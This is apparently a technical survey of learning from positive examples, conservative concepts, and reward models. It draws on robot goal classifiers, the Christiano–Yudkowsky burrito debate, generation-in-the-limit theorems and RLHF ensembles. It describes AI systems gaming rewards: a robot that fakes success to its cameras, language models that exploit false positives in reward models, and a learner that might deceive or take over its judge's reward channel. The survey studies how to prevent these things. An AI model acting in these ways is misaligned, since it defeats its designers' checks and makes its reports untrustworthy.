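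However, an applicant who already qualifies makes no further changes, while a machine that minimises cost will leave an acceptable outcome for a cheaper one. This difference matters when all the examples are good. The class in which a guest refuses at most one filling meets Sharma and Sun's condition, because a single bad example identifies the refused filling. If that filling is rare, the learner will probably see only good examples and accept everything. This causes few errors if orders stay as they are, but a cost-minimising machine may choose the refused filling if it is cheaper. Such a machine needs a least consistent rule for every set of examples, including sets with no bad ones, which is the condition for proper learning without any false positives.

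The theory also assumes that cases really change. In *strategic classification*, people change only how they appear, so the loss compares the rule's answer with what the person originally was. If everyone can imitate everyone else, a rule that accepts one good case also accepts every bad one. Sharma and Sun point out that when improvements are real, a wider range of movement can reduce the error of a memorised list but not increase it, whereas it generally increases error when people are pretending.

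A machine that relies on a camera may be able to do either. A commenter on LessWrong recounts a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, in which a robot learned to recognise when a block was in a slot and then had to put the block there. Instead, it held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it was inside. The commenter thought that adding the robot's joint positions to its data had fixed the problem.

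### Robots that ask about their best guesses

A *goal classifier* is a model that estimates whether an outcome is a success, and its output serves as a reward. In the simplest version, a designer trains it on images of successes and failures, then rewards the robot with log p(success | image). *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure in which the robot reaches states unlike the training images and the classifier wrongly rates some of them as successes. Only false positives cause this problem, because the reward gives the robot no incentive to reach states with low ratings.

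Their solution is to let the robot ask questions during training. At fixed intervals, it shows a person the image it has rated most likely to show a success since the last question. The person answers yes or no, and the classifier learns from the answer.

The usual advice in active learning is to ask about the most uncertain cases. In EnjoySport, for example, the best question was about a day on which the remaining rules split evenly. Singh and colleagues write that asking about uncertain cases worked less well for their robot, though they give no figures. Suppose the classifier assigns a 50% probability of success to each of a thousand blurred images and 99% to one image in which the robot's arm hides the mug. Questions about the blurred images would make the classifier more accurate on average, but the robot would still head for the position that hides the mug. A question about that position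 would remove the false positive.

They combined these questions with an earlier method called VICE, from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for robot learning, explain that VICE adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training set as a failure, so the designer only has to supply images of successes. If the robot finds a false positive and keeps returning to it, the classifier learns to reject it, and the robot has to try something else.

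Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images. They provided 80 images of success for each task, and training took 90 minutes to four hours. The next table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Plain classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
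| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in a gap on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. But ten trials is a small sample, since a robot with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

Exploitation may not explain all of the plain classifier's failures either. In a simulated door-opening task, a robot trained with the plain classifier nearly always failed, but so did one trained with the true success signal. That signal gives no credit for partial progress, so the robot may rarely have received a reward to learn from. The better methods may therefore have helped partly by rewarding progress towards the goal.

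### When successes count as failures

Once the robot starts to succeed, VICE adds those successes to the classifier's training set as failures. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of goal images and robot images, its best output for a given state is g/(g + q), where g is that state's share of the goal images and q is its share of the robot's images.

Suppose half of the goal images show a book in the left gap of a shelf, and half show it in the right gap. At first the robot reaches neither, so the classifier can rate both close to 100%. If the robot then learns to always use the left gap, and we count only its final states, the rating for the left gap falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. The right gap is still rated 100%, so the robot has a reason to abandon a method that works. If it used both gaps equally, each would be rated 50%. A third gap that never appears in the goal images would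 be rated zero once the robot had used it.

VICE partly corrects for this. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where s is the state, a is the robot's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the robot chooses this action in this state, and f is the reward. When the robot's behaviour matches the goal examples, D is ½ everywhere, but f need not be the same everywhere, because it only has to satisfy e^f = π(a | s). As Singh and colleagues explain, f equals the log-probability of success once training has fully converged.

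But π(a | s) covers only the choice of action, so the formula doesn't correct for how often the robot visits a state. The robot therefore still gets less reward for using the left gap when it uses it too often. In effect, the method pushes the robot to reproduce the mix of outcomes in the goal images, although the person may be happy with any one of them.

VICE also needs many goal images to outweigh these false labels and avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues report that it usually used about 50,000 when the robot learned from images. Questions reduce this number because each "yes" adds a goal image, though a "no" adds nothing because VICE already counts that state as a failure.

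### Near misses as negative examples

Another approach is to collect the failures most easily mistaken for successes before training starts. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm on four insertion tasks, such as fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. For each task, an operator first moved the robot by remote control and held down a button whenever the current state was a success. This gave about 1,500 positive images and 3,000 negative ones.

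The operator deliberately included *hard negatives*, failures that look like successes. In some, the module was only partly inserted or sat unevenly, and in others it touched the wrong slot. The researchers then froze the classifier and gave the robot a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of success was above 85%, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, the robot gains nothing by raising the probability from 86% to 99%, so it has less incentive to find strange images that score extremely high. It still has an incentive to finish early, because it acts ten times a second and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 3%. A reward that comes one second sooner is therefore worth about 36% more. If the classifier accepted a half-inserted module, the robot would learn to stop there.

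The trained robots succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. Johannsmeier and Narang write that hard negatives reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable, but they did not test this separately. Their robots had 20 demonstrations per task and a person who corrected them during training, so they searched less freely than a robot that learns by itself.

Hard negatives suit tasks like inserting a part, because an operator can list the main ways to do it badly and show each one to a camera. They would do little against a poison that nobody had thought to include among the negative examples.

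### Is the most probable burrito a conservative one?

A robot that maximises the log-probability of success follows a simple form of Christiano's proposal to make the thing most likely to be a burrito. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this would be enough to make a machine conservative.

Suppose a learner has seen good burritos that were an hour old and bad ones that were a day old. It gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that any burrito up to 12 hours old is good, and 10% to the hypothesis that a good burrito must also have rested for at least half an hour. The probability that a burrito is good is the total probability of the hypotheses under which it is good. This is 90% for burritos less than half an hour old, 100% for those between half an hour and 12 hours old, and zero for older ones. A machine that maximises this probability therefore produces a burrito of ordinary freshness,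 between half an hour and 12 hours old.

In general, a case has a probability of 100% only if every hypothesis with any weight accepts it, which means it belongs to the closure. If the machine can make at least one case in the closure, maximising the probability is as conservative as using the closure. This supports Christiano's side of the argument.

If the learner never considers that a burrito might be too fresh, or if its hypotheses give degrees of confidence instead of a yes or no, the machine may instead make the unnaturally fresh burrito that Yudkowsky described. He also imagined a machine that learns how people classify burritos and then produces a weird object whose appearance makes them certain it is a burrito. For systems not far above human ability, he thought it might be easier to build in conservatism directly.

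Christiano wanted to train the learner with a capable judge. He thought Yudkowsky's doubts about building such a judge were more defensible than Yudkowsky's worry about the learner's mistakes. In the same discussion on LessWrong, Christiano suggested that the judge could evaluate each step of a plan before the learner took it. The judge could also examine the learner's computation and change the learner's training to make that computation easier to understand. He saw the remaining difficulty as a contest between attack and defence, because the learner might think of a deception that a more capable judge had not thought of. Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal assumed that the learner couldn't corrupt the judge's ratings by seizing control of the reward channel.

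In Singh and colleagues' experiments, maximising the output of a plain classifier failed on all three tasks, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's objection. Adding a person who answered a few dozen questions helped a great deal, which gives some support to Christiano's view that a learner can rely on a judge. But the person could easily see whether a book was on the shelf. Someone judging poisoned burritos from photographs would give the wrong answers, and the robot would learn from them.

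### Loopholes in the conservative concept

Yudkowsky also doubted that a conservative concept would withstand a strong search. In his Arbital article, he warns that conservatism must have no loopholes if people rely on it to prevent disasters. A simple, narrow concept might still include a few dangerous cases, and a powerful search could find them.

One of the article's examples is a machine trained to produce smiling faces. If it learns a broad concept, it might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. If it learns a conservative one, it might accept only smiles on real people who are feeling pleasure. If it also kept to familiar methods, it would not invent new drugs, but it could still give people heroin.

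The tightest box can have a loophole of this kind. Suppose a kitchen takes 100 measurements of each burrito, and a burrito is good if its distance from the ideal one (the square root of the sum of the squared deviations) is at most 1. If good burritos are spread evenly over this region, each measurement typically deviates by only about 0.1, and after 1,000 examples the box extends about 0.3 from the ideal in each direction.

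If the machine can save a little money by pushing each measurement to its limit, the cheapest burrito is at a corner of the box. Its distance from the ideal is √(100 × 0.3²) = 3, three times the largest distance the person would accept. Every measurement is within the range of the examples, but no example came close to that combination. The guarantee against false positives fails because the true concept is a ball and the class contains only boxes.

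Yudkowsky suggested two safeguards. A machine could flag any unusual step or outcome and ask a person before going ahead, although this has the usual problems of relying on people to check. Alternatively, the definition of "conservative" could exclude any case that is the only acceptable one with some special property the machine is searching for. In the box, this might rule out the cheapest corner. But Yudkowsky noted that such a definition might run into strange problems of self-reference, because every outcome a machine plans has the special property of having been planned by that machine.

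## Producing a correct output without learning the whole concept

Someone who asks for a sixth burrito needs only one new good burrito. To make it, the machine doesn't have to learn exactly which burritos are good, whereas most of the guarantees so far require a rule that classifies nearly every case correctly. Producing a new correct example is possible for many concepts that no learner can identify from positive examples alone.

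### Naming the concept

In 1967, Gold studied a learner that receives examples forever. An adversary chooses a concept from a list the learner knows, then shows its members one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each example, the learner names a concept on the list. It achieves *identification in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

If the adversary also shows bad cases, with correct labels, the learner can succeed on every list by naming the first concept that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong concept ahead of the true one misclassifies some case, and that case eventually appears.

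A learner given only positive examples can fail to identify the concept even when the list of possible concepts is simple. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain why in *Language Generation in the Limit* using arithmetic progressions, but the same argument works with a simpler list. Suppose the concept is either "all integers" or "all integers from −s upward", where s is 0 or any positive integer.

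1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it continued like this forever, the concept would be "0 and above", so the learner must name that concept at some point.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary shows −1, then continues with larger numbers until the learner names "−1 and above".
3. The adversary then shows −2, and repeats the process forever.

Every integer eventually appears, so the concept is "all integers". But the learner has named a wrong concept infinitely many times.

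In 1980, Angluin found the exact condition for success, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. Every concept on the list must have a *tell-tale set*, a finite set of its members that no strictly smaller concept on the list contains. The concept "−5 and above" has the tell-tale set {−5}. "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers also fits the smaller concept "−s and above" for some s.

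If every concept has a tell-tale set, the learner can choose the first concept that fits the examples and whose entire tell-tale set has appeared among them. A concept that is too broad never meets the second condition, because the true concept is smaller and, by definition, no smaller concept contains the whole tell-tale set.

The example of the guest who refuses at most one filling fails Angluin's condition if there are infinitely many fillings. However many fillings the guest has accepted, the next might be the one they refuse, so "every filling" has no tell-tale set.

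### Producing a new member

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but changed the task. After each example, a generator must output a case that has not appeared yet, and from some point on all its outputs must belong to the target concept. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every list of concepts, provided each concept has infinitely many members.

In the integer example, a generator that has seen 3 can safely output 4 without identifying the true concept, because every concept that fits contains 4. The guest example is harder because the closure, the set of items in every concept that fits, contains only the fillings already served. The generator must output fillings outside the closure and still eventually get them right.

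A natural method is to use the first concept on the list until an example contradicts it. Suppose the fillings are numbered and "every filling" comes first on the list. No example can contradict that concept, so the generator always serves the lowest-numbered filling that hasn't appeared among the examples. If filling 5 is forbidden, fillings 1 to 4 eventually appear but 5 never does, and from then on the generator serves filling 5 every time.

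Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this with what they call *critical* concepts. A concept is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier concept on the list that also fits. At step t, the algorithm looks at the first t concepts, takes the last critical one and outputs a new member of it. The proof has three parts:

- The critical concepts are nested, with each one inside those before it.
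- The true concept eventually becomes critical and stays so. Only finitely many concepts come before it, and each of these either contains it or lacks one of its members. Once those missing members have appeared, no concept of the second kind fits.
- From then on, the last critical concept is either the true one or one that lies inside it, so every output is good.

For the guest, suppose the list continues with "every filling except 1", "every filling except 2" and so on. Once the algorithm has looked far enough down the list, it skips the lowest-numbered filling it hasn't seen and serves the next one. After fillings 1 to 4 have appeared, it never serves filling 5.

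Before that, the generator may well serve the forbidden filling. If filling 4 has appeared but 3 hasn't, it skips 3 and serves 5. Nobody tells it about the mistake. The theorem doesn't bound the number of mistakes or the time of the last one, so it offers little assurance when one mistake can poison someone.

The guarantee is stronger for a finite list of concepts, because a fixed number of examples is enough. The closure is always an overlap of concepts on the list, and a finite list has only finitely many overlaps. Once there are more examples than the largest finite overlap has members, the closure must be infinite, so the generator can safely output new cases from it. No fixed number of examples guarantees identification. If the concept is either "all numbers" or "even numbers", even examples fit both, however many there are.

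This number can still be large. Suppose two concepts share exactly 1,000 cases. If the adversary shows those first, the generator then has no safe new case until the 1,001st example. Asking about one case that belongs to only one of the concepts would identify the correct concept before any examples arrive. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows more generally that with f questions, the generator needs no more examples than it would need for the hardest sublist with f fewer concepts.

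A generator that can ask questions may also be able to prove that its outputs are good. According to *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026), this depends on finite sets of good and bad cases that act as witnesses. In the guest example, the forbidden filling is such a witness, since one "no" shows that the guest accepts all the others. But if the guest accepts everything, no finite number of "yes" answers can show that the remaining fillings are acceptable.

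### Correct but narrow

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition of generation allows a generator to leave out some good cases forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can leave out nearly all good cases. Suppose rule 0 accepts every filling and, for each n ≥ 1, rule n accepts the first 2n fillings and, after those, only fillings whose position in the list is a multiple of 2^n.

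After fillings 1 to 20 have appeared, the last critical rule is rule 10, which accepts no new fillings except the multiples of 1,024. After 40 fillings, the algorithm has moved to rule 20, which accepts fewer than one new filling in a million. If the guest likes every filling, all of these outputs are correct, but the algorithm leaves out almost everything the guest would enjoy.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They compare the early errors to hallucination, since those outputs fit some possible concept but not the true one.

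Like other false negatives, these omissions matter for a goal mainly if the machine can't make any of the few burritos it still accepts, or if the person wants variety.

Full breadth is as hard as identification, because a generator that serves every good filling and no bad one has to leave out exactly the forbidden one, which amounts to naming it. The survey in *Flood and Harvest* (2026) lists a 2025 result that, without negative examples, breadth in this strict sense is possible only under Angluin's condition, and that negative examples make it possible even when the condition fails.

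Researchers have since studied weaker demands. One measure of breadth is density, roughly the share of the good cases that the generator eventually covers. The same survey credits Kleinberg and Wei (2025) with proving that some positive density can be achieved for every countable list, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that breadth generally becomes impossible again if the generator must eventually stop making errors and also produce the cases on time. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of concepts for which a generator can eventually stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of the good cases, and allowing errors, however frequent, would not let it cover more.

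### Pairs with one bad case

Negative information can be useful even when it is very weak. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of cases and knows only that exactly one case in each pair is good. For example, a guest might look at two burritos and say, "I'd eat only one of these," without saying which.

If the guest refuses a single filling, every such pair contains it. The pair "peanuts and rice" shows that the forbidden filling is one of those two, so all the others are safe. A second pair, "peanuts and beans", shows that it is peanuts.

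A learner can also recover from mistakes in pairs that it couldn't recover from in positive examples. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one filling is forbidden, and an adversary may include one wrong example. The adversary can show the forbidden filling once as good, so that every filling appears and the learner can't tell which one is forbidden. A wrong pair is one that doesn't contain the forbidden filling. By counting how many pairs leave out each filling, the learner can recover from any finite number of wrong pairs, even if it doesn't know the number.

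Pairs can also be worse than positive examples. Suppose a guest eats either only vegetarian burritos or only meat ones. One good burrito shows which, but pairs with one burrito of each kind never do. Li and colleagues prove that correct pairs identify the concept exactly when Angluin's condition holds and any two concepts on the list are either nested, or share at least one case and together cover all cases.

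### How many examples a generator needs

Results about the limit don't give sample sizes. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study a version with sample sizes. Each case has n yes-or-no attributes, and the examples are drawn uniformly at random from all the good cases. The learner must return a program that generates random cases from a distribution within total variation distance ε of that uniform distribution, so its outputs are bad with probability at most ε. The program also can't just repeat its training examples unless they already include most of the good cases.

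If computing time doesn't matter, the number of examples the learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, as in ordinary PAC learning. The learner finds the smallest rule that fits the examples and returns random items that satisfy it. This works because the learner knows that the good examples are spread evenly, which gives it the equivalent of a perfect reference sample.

Under a cryptographic assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues describe a class of rules for which no fast program can learn from positive examples how to generate correct outputs, even though a program can quickly find a rule that fits any labelled examples and quickly sample from any single rule. One of their methods is fast if the program can also sample from the overlap of up to n rules. Overlaps also matter for learning yes-or-no concepts from positive examples.

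### One correct answer per question

For a language model, the concept is the set of correct answers, which differs for each question, and the model has to give one answer from that set. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model on questions paired with good answers, often written by experts. Each pair, called a demonstration, shows one correct answer and gives no information about the others.

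*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this stage with a *reward function*, a rule that marks each possible answer to a question as correct or incorrect. The learner has a finite class R of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and it assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, which is called *maximum likelihood*. This works well if the demonstrator's habits come from a small class of possibilities, but those habits may be much more complicated than the goal. A mathematics question can have millions of correct written solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation. If every answer were correct, a learner could succeed without any demonstrations, but it could never learn exactly how one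 demonstrator would answer questions it hasn't seen.

Suppose a kitchen makes 200 kinds of burrito. List A has 101 of them and list B has 100, with only the plain burrito on both. A guest accepts only the burritos on list A, and the demonstrator always shows the plain one. A learner compares two models, one that picks evenly from list A and one that picks evenly from list B. The plain burrito has a probability of 1/101 under the list A model and 1/100 under the list B model, so a learner using maximum likelihood chooses list B, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. It then serves an acceptable burrito only 1% of the time.

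As in the number example from Arbital, preferring the narrower rule is sound only if the examples are random draws from the concept.

Letting the model use any mixture of correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each guest accepts either only plain burritos or both plain and peanut ones, and every demonstration uses a plain burrito. A model could serve plain burritos to the guests in its training data and peanut ones to all new guests, and no other model would give the demonstrations a higher probability. Maximum likelihood therefore allows the learner to choose this model but doesn't require it.

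In both examples, the learner could avoid mistakes by serving the plain burrito, which every remaining candidate accepts. With many candidates, there is often no output that they all accept.

### Betting against its own answer

When the candidates disagree, the learner could give the answer that most of them accept, then discard any candidate that rejects the demonstration. In the earlier setting, where the learner found out about each mistake, this majority vote made at most 20 mistakes for 2^20 hypotheses. Here the learner sees only a correct answer, which nearly all the candidates may accept, and isn't told whether its own answer was right. Joshi and colleagues show that with a million candidates, it can make almost half a million mistakes.

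The solution gives each candidate a weight, starting at 1. The learner chooses the answer with the highest total weight and updates the weights after it sees the demonstration. Suppose it has four candidates for what a guest accepts. Rice has a total weight of 3 and beans a total of 2, so the learner serves rice. The demonstrator then shows beans.

| What the candidate accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
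|---|---|---|
| Rice only | 1 | 0 |
| Rice and fish | 1 | 0 |
| Rice and beans | 1 | 1 |
| Beans only | 1 | 2 |

The first two candidates reject the demonstration, so they must be wrong. The last one accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. The learner doubles that candidate's weight, which allows for the possibility that its own answer was wrong.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so the candidates that drop to zero remove at least as much weight as the doubling adds. Each time the learner is wrong, the weight of the true reward function doubles. After M mistakes, that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the original total, |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates.

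To answer new questions after training, the learner goes through m demonstrations once and records its weights at each step. For each new question, it picks one of these steps at random and answers as it would have done then. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m

For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5,300 demonstrations. The number of possible answers does not affect this number. If the demonstrator sometimes gives poor answers, a version of the method can still do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but the number of demonstrations may grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

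The method also works when the learner may give k answers and only one needs to be correct, which suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. The limit on mistakes falls to log base k + 1 of |R|, so with nine answers and a million candidates, the learner fails at most six times.

The learner never needs to work out which reward function is true, because it limits its mistakes under all of them at once.

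### When one "no" is worth any number of demonstrations

A bound that depends on |R| gives no guarantee for infinite classes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies infinite classes, assuming that each question has at most ℓ correct answers. It compares three kinds of training data. The learner may see all the correct answers to each question, propose one answer and hear whether it is correct, or see one demonstration.

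If the number of possible answers is finite, the first two kinds of data can teach exactly the same classes. Demonstrations can teach fewer, as a class with only three possible answers shows. Suppose a kitchen serves a new guest each time and offers beans, chicken and fish. There are two possibilities:

- Every guest accepts beans and exactly one of the other two fillings, and nothing about a guest indicates which.
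- No guest accepts beans, but every guest accepts both chicken and fish.

The demonstrator always shows chicken or fish, so both possibilities can produce the same demonstrations. Suppose the second possibility has probability 1/3, and half of the guests accept chicken under the first. The next table shows how likely the learner is to make an error when it serves someone new.

| Filling served | When it is wrong | Probability |
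|---|---|---|
| Beans | The second possibility is true | 1/3 |
| Chicken | The first is true, and this guest accepts fish | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| Fish | The first is true, and this guest accepts chicken | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |

Every choice is wrong a third of the time, no matter how many other guests the learner has seen. But if the learner asks one guest about beans, it never makes another mistake, because it can serve beans to everyone after a "yes" and chicken to everyone after a "no". A single demonstration of beans would also be enough, but the demonstrator never has to give one.

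Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from complete lists of correct answers. A demonstration that several hypotheses accept can't distinguish between them, so the learner has to find answers they all accept. In the example, the overlap of the two possibilities leaves each guest with one filling, chicken or fish, in no particular pattern. No finite sample could teach the learner which filling each guest gets if the number of guests is unlimited.

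The number ℓ + 1 comes from a short argument. Suppose a group of hypotheses has no answer in common for a question. We take one of them, which accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers we pick a hypothesis from the group that rejects it. These hypotheses, at most ℓ + 1 in total, already have no answer in common, so there is no need to check larger groups.

### Why three correct answers can cost a million examples

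Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need a great many. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number grows at most as (1/ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers per question, and that some classes need this many. These bounds leave out logarithmic factors and the dimension of the class. With ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 3, (1/ε)^ℓ is a million.

The exponent arises because a demonstration is certain to contradict at least one of a group of hypotheses only if they have no answer in common. Suppose that for some question, every answer is wrong under at least 1% of the remaining hypotheses, by weight. A hypothesis drawn at random accepts at most three answers. If we draw three more, one for each of those answers, each has at least a 1% chance of rejecting its answer, so the chance that all four have no answer in common may be as low as one in a million. Any four hypotheses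 that fit a demonstration have that answer in common. The learner may therefore need about a million demonstrations to eliminate hypotheses that disagree this rarely, even though they still cause an error of 1%.

A version of Hanneke and colleagues' worst case shows how this can happen. Suppose guests differ in three traits, each with 50 possible values, which makes 125,000 kinds of guest. The fillings are again beans, chicken and fish. Each filling is tied to one trait, and guests with one particular value of that trait reject it. The learner doesn't know these values. But each kind of guest always accepts its favourite filling, which was chosen by a coin toss between beans and chicken.

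The demonstrator always shows the favourite, so the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which values lead to rejection. When a new kind of guest arrives, fish is wrong with probability 1/50. Beans and chicken are each wrong with probability 1/100, because each has an even chance of being the favourite. To get well below 1% error overall, the learner has to see a large share of the 125,000 kinds. With complete lists of correct answers or with yes-or-no answers, the number of examples would grow only as 1/ε.

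Joshi and colleagues' bound doesn't contradict this. There are more than 2^125,000 ways to assign the favourites and the rejected values, so even the logarithm of the number of candidates is very large. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that some classes of the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

The problem is worse when no hypothesis is exactly right. Suppose a guest accepts fillings A and B, but not C, on two thirds of days, and only C on the rest. The demonstrator shows each filling equally often. Serving C is wrong two thirds of the time, and serving A or B is wrong one third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if A or B were the filling accepted alone, so a learner can do no better than pick at random, which is wrong 4/9 of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

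### Pretraining, changed questions and longer tasks

These theorems describe a learner whose only prior knowledge is a class of candidates. A language model already knows a great deal from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Like the cook who knows about peanut allergies, it may avoid mistakes that the demonstrations don't rule out. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to use this knowledge and which class of reward functions would suit a pretrained model.

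Without such knowledge, their guarantee is far too weak for large networks. They suggest counting 32 bits for each parameter of the network that computes the reward. For a network with a billion parameters, the formula then requires about seven trillion demonstrations at ε = 0.05. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every possible setting of the parameters. The bound therefore can't explain why fine-tuning works with much smaller datasets. Experiments would have to show whether a pretrained model also needs wrong answers to learn from.

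The limit of 19 mistakes for a million candidates holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as a correct demonstration follows each answer. Once the demonstrations stop, the learner has only the bound on its error rate. Like other PAC guarantees, that bound doesn't hold if the distribution of questions changes.

Both models also treat a complete answer as a single choice. This is reasonable for a written proof, and Joshi and colleagues extend their results to tasks with several steps if each step has a fixed effect. The results don't cover a robot whose actions have unpredictable effects. If such a robot drops a tortilla, it may face a situation that no demonstrator faced. Even if each step had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the robot would have only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

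## Reward models and alignment training in current language models

Demonstrations are usually only the first stage in training a language model to behave as its developers want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people will choose. Finally, the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

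The usual reward model gives each response a score r and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores 2 points more than another should win about 88% of the time. Human comparisons provide some negative information, because one response in each pair loses. But the loser may still be good, and if no response in the data has a particular fault, the comparisons provide no evidence about it.

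Training the language model to produce high-scoring answers can teach it to produce the reward model's false positives. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists common results of this *reward hacking*: repetitive answers, excessive caution and answers that miss the question. The standard safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from those of the version fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

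### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start. The models in this *ensemble* fit the data about equally well but may score other responses differently, much like a small sample from a version space. If developers use the lowest score that any model gives a response, the response passes a threshold only when all its scores do. Taking the lowest score is therefore the most specific rule that this sample supports.

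That rule can be much broader than the closure. In EnjoySport, 16 days satisfy both "sunny" and "warm air", but only 8 satisfy all six surviving rules. Suppose one in ten of the reward models that training could produce would reject a certain bad response. A random ensemble of five has a 41% chance of including such a model, and an ensemble of 50 has a 99.5% chance. If training never produces a model that rejects the response, a larger ensemble doesn't help.

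The analogy is loose in other ways too. Miao and colleagues' standard reward models predicted only 70% to 75% of people's choices correctly on new comparisons from the training datasets, so they were far from fitting every example. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one member's scores changes none of its predictions, but that member will then hardly ever give the lowest score, so developers have to put the members on a common scale before comparing their scores.

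In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They scored each response by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods practically eliminated reward hacking when the researchers sampled many answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest score. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members could make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning.

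Reward models in an ensemble can make the same errors when they share training data. People often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing. If five reward models all learn this from the same comparisons, the lowest of their five scores will also be higher for the longer answer.

Miao and colleagues tested ensembles again in 2025, on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared each ensemble with their own method, InfoRM, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The next table shows InfoRM's lead (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) on a set of requests for help, so a smaller lead means a stronger opponent.

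| Language model | Lead over a single reward model | Lead over an ensemble's average score | Lead over an ensemble's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 | 33.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.4 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 12.8 | 28.6 |

By this indirect measure, both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model on all four language models, but using the lowest score did better than using the average only on the two Llama models. Some of the benefit of ensembles may therefore come from averaging out random errors, which has little to do with choosing a narrow rule.

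### A penalty for unusual responses

InfoRM uses a single reward model, but it compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Its training objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of responses, S is their compressed representation and Y is the person's choice. I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. The first term favours representations that predict people's choices, and the second penalises any other information the representations retain, such as the length of the responses. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

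Miao and colleagues then treat the fine-tuned model's responses as the good examples for a one-class method. If these have average representation μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new response with representation s is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which Barkley and colleagues also used to detect unfamiliar cases. The language model then trains on the reward r − γ · D(s), where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

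For example, suppose the representation has two independent features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among ordinary responses. A response that deviates by 2 units in the first feature has a distance of 1, and one that deviates by 2 units in the second has a distance of 4. If their original scores are 3 and 4 and γ is 0.5, the penalty lowers the scores to 2.5 and 2, which reverses their order.

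Across all four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were much further from the average than other responses. On requests for help, Llama2-7B trained with both InfoRM and the distance penalty won 59.8% of comparisons with a single reward model and lost 10.9%. Compared with using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward, it won 45.5% and lost 16.7%.

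When Miao and colleagues used each penalty with InfoRM on Llama2-7B, the distance penalty beat the usual KL penalty 57% to 13% on requests for help, but only 30% to 24% on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm. Reward hacking was more common on the second kind. GPT-4 both judged the quality of the responses and identified the hacked ones, so a fault it overlooked could go undetected in both measurements.

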